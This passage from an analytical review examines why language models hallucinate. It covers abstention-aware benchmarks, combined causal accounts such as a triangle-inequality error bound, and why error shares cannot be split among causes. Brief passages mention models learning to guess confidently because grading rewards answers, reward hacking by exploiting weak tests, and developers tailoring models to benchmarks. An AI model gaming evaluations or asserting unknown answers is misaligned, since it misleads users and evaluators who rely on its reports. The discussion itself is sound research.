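A model's hallucination rate has to be read together with its accuracy, because a low rate alone does not make a model useful. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1 percent.

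### Whether developers responded to the new scoring

Google's models changed most clearly. Gemini 3 Pro had led because of its accuracy, while hallucination rates remained high. Within a year, Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11 percent, and Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4 percent, the lowest of any model on the new version of the test. The timing fits the incentive account, since the change followed a prominent test that penalizes errors. But Google may have been responding to customers, or the improvement may have come from training changes unrelated to the test.

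Companies have also begun to report results differently, though not uniformly. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's early 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 as reporting a net score that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. They cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3, a few months earlier, as an example of making accuracy the headline result on SimpleQA, which SimpleQA's creators had not intended.

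Tests that account for abstention have also spread. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes AA-Omniscience among its measures of factuality. Artificial Analysis now also uses a version of the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam that lets models decline to answer. Its version of a legal benchmark by the company Harvey gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other criterion.

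General rankings still give little weight to abstention. Version 5 of the Intelligence Index, announced in October 2026, gives AA-Omniscience 15 percent of the total weight, with 10 percent for accuracy and 5 percent for avoiding hallucination (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The announcement mentions no credit for abstaining in the other eight tests.

Guessing can lower a model's total score even though accuracy has double weight. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 5 wrong, and abstains on 35. It then guesses on 10 of the 35 and gets 3 of them right. Its accuracy rises from 60 to 63 percent, which adds 0.3 points to the index. Its hallucination rate rises from 5 in 40 to 12 in 37, or from 12.5 to 32.4 percent. If the second component is 100 percent minus this rate, the model loses about 1 point on it, and its total score falls by about 0.7 points.

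Artificial Analysis evidently believes that developers tailor models to tests. In September 2026, it gave private questions more weight in its index "to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). This precaution mainly concerns training on the test questions, which differs from learning to guess. At least on AA-Omniscience, there is little sign of such training. Across 86 models, scores on the public questions averaged 0.2 points lower than scores on the private ones, whereas training on the public questions should have made them higher.

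None of these comparisons isolates the effect of scoring on model development. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, for example, may differ in data, size, fine-tuning, rewards and the amount of reasoning before an answer. Some of the Claude entries name a second model as a fallback, so their scores may not come from a single model. The open checkpoints that Naboulsi studied avoid many of these differences, but comparing them shows the effect of each whole post-training stage, not of the reward within it.

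Companies could provide better evidence by publishing the scores of the candidate models they rejected. If they had repeatedly rejected versions that gave fewer false answers, and did so because of lower accuracy scores, benchmarks would have shaped the released models as the incentive account describes. If the rejected versions were no more cautious than the released ones, guessing would more likely come from how the companies train every candidate.

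## Attempts to combine the explanations

Released models differ in data, rewards and decoding, so explaining why one hallucinates more than another will probably take more than one cause. Many authors have tried to combine the causes. A good combination should predict something that the separate accounts do not, such as how the effect of one cause depends on another, but few attempts so far do this.

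### Lists of causes by stage

The most common approach sorts causes by the stage at which they arise. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) describes a 2023 survey that named four sources: flawed or missing knowledge, overconfidence, misleading post-training, and the strategy for generating text. The August 2026 survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* sorts causes into data, training and inference (the use of a finished model), and pairs each cause with a trigger and a visible result. For example, a model writing a biography may pick "doctor" for someone who was a lawyer, then build the rest of the story on that error.

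The survey argues that the causes of hallucination carry over from one stage to the next, so fixing one stage is not enough. This could be turned into a prediction that if poor data does most of its harm through poor decoding, better decoding should help most in models trained on poor data. But the survey does not estimate the size of any such effect. It also omits binary grading, a central part of the incentive account, from its list of causes.

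*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* attributes hallucination to four sources: the limits of computation and learning, flaws in the data, evaluation that rewards guessing, and a conflict between creativity and accuracy. In its account, the first two guarantee some errors and grading amplifies them. If "amplify" means "multiply", the same change in grading should remove more falsehoods from a model with more gaps in its knowledge, though the paper does not draw this conclusion. Its proposed remedy is a scoring rule under which a model could get the best score by refusing every question. The rule gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 1 − λ(1 − p) for an abstention, where p is the model's chance of being right and λ is at most 1. Abstaining therefore never earns less on average than answering. With p at 80 percent and λ at 0.5, for example, answering earns 0.8 points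 on average and abstaining earns 0.9.

The surveys also assign the same cause to different stages. "Hallucinations in LLMs" puts snowballing, the build-up of errors, under inference. "On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale" treats it as a problem of data, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) as a problem of training. Each choice is defensible, because a model learns from text that people wrote and then has to continue text that contains its own mistakes. The stage label therefore doesn't settle which change would prevent the errors.

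The three accounts even differ on how temperature affects hallucination. "Hallucinations in LLMs" says that low temperature makes it worse, while the other two attribute it to high temperature. Experiments by Lee and colleagues and by Ivgi and colleagues support the second view on average, but both effects can occur. Lowering the temperature makes a model more likely to give the answer that training made most probable, which tends to help if that answer is right and hurt if it is wrong. "Hallucinations in LLMs" covers part of this condition when it explains that low temperature can amplify wrong associations from training. A combined explanation should include links between causes, such as the way temperature's effect depends on training.

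### Explanations described as complementary

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* presents a questionnaire about how reliable people find a chatbot, and reviews the causes of hallucination as background. It lists three "complementary explanations". The first covers both pretraining and binary grading, the second is the proof by Xu and colleagues that hallucination is inevitable, and the third is that human feedback teaches models to agree with users. The paper derives none of these from another. The first two also conflict over whether hallucination is inevitable, since Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates. The review usefully predicts that a model which accepts a user's correction may only be going along with the user, but this prediction follows from the third explanation alone.

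Ackermann and Emanuilov rank the explanations rather than combine them. In their comparison, missing data explains errors about rare facts but not why hallucination persists after fine-tuning, whereas their own account, based on the structure of transformers, explains why no current architecture can eliminate it. The other accounts together help explain the persistence, because fine-tuning examples that always contain an answer, or rewards for guessing, could sustain it. Their claim that elimination is impossible is a prediction, but it would have to specify how many questions a model must answer, because Jha and colleagues trained a transformer that refused every question and so stated no falsehoods.

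*Do You Remember?* (2026) offers a "unified theory" in one formula:

hallucination ∝ F × (1 − C)

Here 1 − C is the information lost when training compresses a huge body of text into a model, and F is the freedom the model has when it turns what remains back into text. Because the formula is a product, it predicts that halving either factor halves hallucination and that each factor matters less when the other is small, which is more specific than a list of causes. However, the paper ties high freedom to having many valid outputs. A question about a birthday has only one, yet models still get nearly all unknown birthdays wrong when they answer.

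The paper also dismisses reinforcement learning from human feedback as treating symptoms. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a different reward, but it removed most of their model's wrong answers on PopQA while its recall hardly changed. If the aim is to explain false answers, the explanation has to account for training that removes so many of them.

*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) proposes a mechanism that connects training and generation. Training leaves strong associations between concepts that often occur together, and these can override the prompt as the model processes it. This resembles Hu and colleagues' explanation of why a model names Einstein when the description rules him out. A score for how closely the model's final internal representation follows the prompt correlated with the hallucination rate at −0.863. The correlation does not show that departing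 from the prompt in this way causes the errors, and the mechanism does not explain why a model answers rather than abstains.

### A sum of two errors

Kalai and colleagues' comparison with classification unites several causes of error in pretraining, but they need a separate proof for grading. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUGUARD*, attempt a single bound that covers both training and generation. They represent every answer as a point in a space, where the position of the point stands for the answer's meaning. Let u* be the point for the correct answer, u the point for the answer the model writes, and ū the average of the points for all the answers it might write, weighted by their probabilities. Then

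‖u* − u‖ ≤ ‖u* − ū‖ + ‖u − ū‖

where the double bars mean distance. Zeng and colleagues call the first term on the right data-driven and the second reasoning-driven. If the answers were arrows shot at a target, the first term would be the distance from the bullseye to the centre of the cluster, and the second would be the distance from that centre to one particular arrow.

This step is the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. It would hold with any other point in place of ū, so it says nothing about language models by itself. The substance is in the limits that Zeng and colleagues then place on each term. Their limit on the data-driven term rises with the mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning. Their limit on the reasoning-driven term is proportional to

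e^(βT) − 1

where T is the length of the answer and β measures how much a small disturbance grows at each step. With β at 0.01, doubling an answer from 100 to 200 words raises this factor from 1.7 to 6.4.

The separate accounts do not relate length to instability in this way. But the theorem sets only an upper limit on error, and the real error can be far below it, so a long answer with no more errors than a short one would not contradict the theorem.

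The bound assumes that the points have a well-defined average, that changing a few characters moves a point only a limited distance, and that small disturbances inside the model change the average answer smoothly. None of these assumptions makes distance a measure of falsehood. "1961" and "1962" differ by one character, so the second assumption limits how far apart they can be, even if only one is correct. A true answer worded differently from the reference still has a distance above zero.

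The two terms also fail to match the training and generation accounts, because they separate errors by whether they vary between samples. In the earlier example of Obama's year of birth, the model gives 1961 a probability of 80 percent and 1962 a probability of 20 percent. If 1961 is at 0 on a line and 1962 is at 1, the average is at 0.2. When the model writes 1962, the data-driven term is 0.2 and the reasoning-driven term is 0.8, even though the model's preferred answer is correct and greedy decoding would reduce both terms to zero. Greedy decoding always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so the reasoning-driven term is zero and every error counts as data-driven, including any false claim that follows from a mistaken first word.

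The bound has no separate term for incentives. If a reward teaches a model to guess, the guesses move the average answer and so change the "data-driven" term, even though the data about the world are the same. The bound also treats an abstention as an error, because "I don't know" is not at the same point as the correct date.

Zeng and colleagues found that logical missteps made up 88.9 percent of errors on a test of following instructions and about 98 percent on a mathematics test. Most of the other errors were factual. These error types don't show whether data, rewards or decoding caused the mistakes. The researchers also built a score for detecting hallucinations, which generally did better than 11 existing methods. But the score is the sum of two quantities, one that should be high when data-driven error is small and one that is high when instability is large. It therefore does not follow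 from the bound, and its success is not evidence for the bound.

### Changing what counts as a hallucination

Liu and colleagues try to give hallucination a single definition rather than combine explanations of its causes. They define it as an inaccurate internal picture of the world that shows in a model's output. To apply the definition, a tester has to specify which facts count as true, which of them are available to the model, and which source prevails when sources conflict. An output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard.

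They distinguish this from incentive errors, in which a model may know that it is uncertain but has learned to sound confident anyway. If these are not hallucinations, part of the incentive account explains something other than hallucination. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) makes a similar distinction for programs that write code. It classifies exploiting a weak test as reward hacking, but calling a nonexistent function as hallucination, because "nothing rewarded the fabrication". Supporters of the incentive account claim that training rewarded giving an answer when the model lacked one, which doesn't require that anyone rewarded that particular fabrication.

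Liu and colleagues' formal definition does not support excluding guesses made when a model has some sign that it does not know the answer. The definition depends only on whether a claim is false, so DeepSeek-V3's invented birthdays count whether or not the model had any such sign. They also write that a model with an excellent internal picture of the world could still hallucinate by making overconfident statements. Excluding knowing guesses would affect comparisons such as the one between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which had about the same knowledge but very different rates of false answers. Some of that difference might then not be a difference in hallucination, although users would receive the same false answers.

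In reply to Kalai and colleagues, Liu and colleagues imagine a program that browses the web and does not know that a page has a "Submit" button. The program can admit its uncertainty but still can't finish the task. This is a fair objection to treating abstention as a complete remedy, but not to the claim that grading causes false answers.

This definition helps predict which remedies will work, though not how often a model will hallucinate. Retrieving documents should help when the documents contain the truth, but much less when the truth depends on the current state of a program. The definition also suggests better experiments. In Liu and colleagues' chess example, a computer can check every claim about a position, and researchers can vary how much information the model sees while keeping the position the same. If they also varied the scoring rule and the decoding, they could measure how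 all three factors interact.

### Why the shares do not add up

Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions and does not know the answers to 300 of them. It answers 90 percent of those 300 anyway, always wrongly, which produces 270 errors. It also gets 5 percent of the 700 questions it knows wrong, which adds 35 errors, for a total of 305. The table shows the effect of three changes, each made alone.

| Change | Errors left | Errors removed |
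|---|---|---|
| The model learns every answer | 50 | 255 |
| It answers only 10 percent of the questions it does not know | 65 | 240 |
| It slips on only 1 percent of the questions it knows | 277 | 28 |

The reductions sum to 523, although there were only 305 errors, because the first two changes prevent many of the same errors. A false answer to an unknown question occurs only if the model lacks the relevant knowledge and answers anyway, so changing either condition prevents the error.

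Making all three changes leaves 10 errors and removes 295. The credit that each change receives then depends on the order.

| Order of changes | Removed by knowledge | Removed by abstention | Removed by fewer slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, abstention, fewer slips | 255 | 0 | 40 |
| Abstention, knowledge, fewer slips | 15 | 240 | 40 |
| Abstention, fewer slips, knowledge | 27 | 240 | 28 |
| Fewer slips, knowledge, abstention | 267 | 0 | 28 |

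Preventing slips removes more errors after the model has learned everything, because it then has more known answers to get wrong. Averaging over all six possible orders would attribute 141 errors to knowledge, 120 to abstention and 34 to fewer slips. These figures sum to 295, but only because of the decision to average, and no experiment on the model could show that they are the true shares.

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty. *On the evolution of concepts* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) describes an imaginary group of 1,000 people with 35 cases of disease, of which 21 need both smoking and asbestos. Removing only smoking would prevent 30 cases and removing only asbestos would prevent 25. These add up to 55, more than the total number of cases, because the 21 are counted twice. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) explains that the strength of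 a cause depends on how common its partner causes are. Similarly, if the model in the example lacked 30 answers rather than 300, the same change in its willingness to answer would prevent 24 errors instead of 240.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin illustrated the problem in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974) with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks measures his contribution. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick does not measure their contributions. The philosopher Elliott Sober gave a contrasting case from physics in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988). Gravity and electrical force can each have a definite share in a particle's acceleration because the two forces add.

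Lewontin objected to a statistical method that divides the differences among people into parts due to genes and to environment. The result depends on which people and environments are in the sample. Even if a trait's variation is entirely genetic in one population, a simple change in the environment could still change the trait completely. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (Northcott, 2006) extends this criticism and proposes a different measure of causal strength.

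Comparisons of language models can mislead in the same way. The difference between o4-mini's and GPT-5-mini's rates of false answers came almost entirely from how often they answered, but this does not mean that knowledge has little effect on either rate. If o4-mini had learned the answers to the questions it got wrong, most of its false answers would also have disappeared.

### When shares can be assigned

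In the invented example, 35 of the 305 errors, or 11 percent, can reasonably be attributed to slips in generation, because the model knows the answers to those questions. Each of the other 270 required both a gap in the model's knowledge and a guess, so nobody can divide them between the training and incentive explanations.

With a real model, researchers would first have to find out which answers it knows. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) proposes a practical test that credits a model with accessible knowledge if it gives the right answer under an equivalent phrasing, a different instruction or another decoding setting. Lucky guesses could distort the result, because a model picking at random among four options has about a 94 percent chance of being right at least once in ten attempts.

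Some errors will still be hard to classify. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) reports that, of 200 hallucinations inspected in models that process images as well as text, about 16 percent came from faulty perception, 20 percent from faulty reasoning, and about 10 percent from both. If these groups do not overlap, more than half of the cases fitted none of them.

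Another difficulty is that the willingness to answer is a behaviour that is easy to confuse with its causes. A reward, a set of fine-tuning examples or an instruction in the prompt can each make a model answer more often. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticizes Lewontin's own examples for the same confusion, because they don't separate effects from the measurable factors that produce them. Even if researchers knew exactly how many errors came from guessing, they would need experiments like those of Wei and colleagues, who changed only the reward, to find out how many came from grading.

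Assigning each cause a share also makes sense when the effects add, as those of training and decoding nearly did in the 2022 experiment by Lee and colleagues. One could fairly attribute about two-thirds of their model's improvement to the additional training and one-third to the better decoding. Those shares apply only to the particular changes they made. The effects might no longer add if either the training or the decoding changed more.
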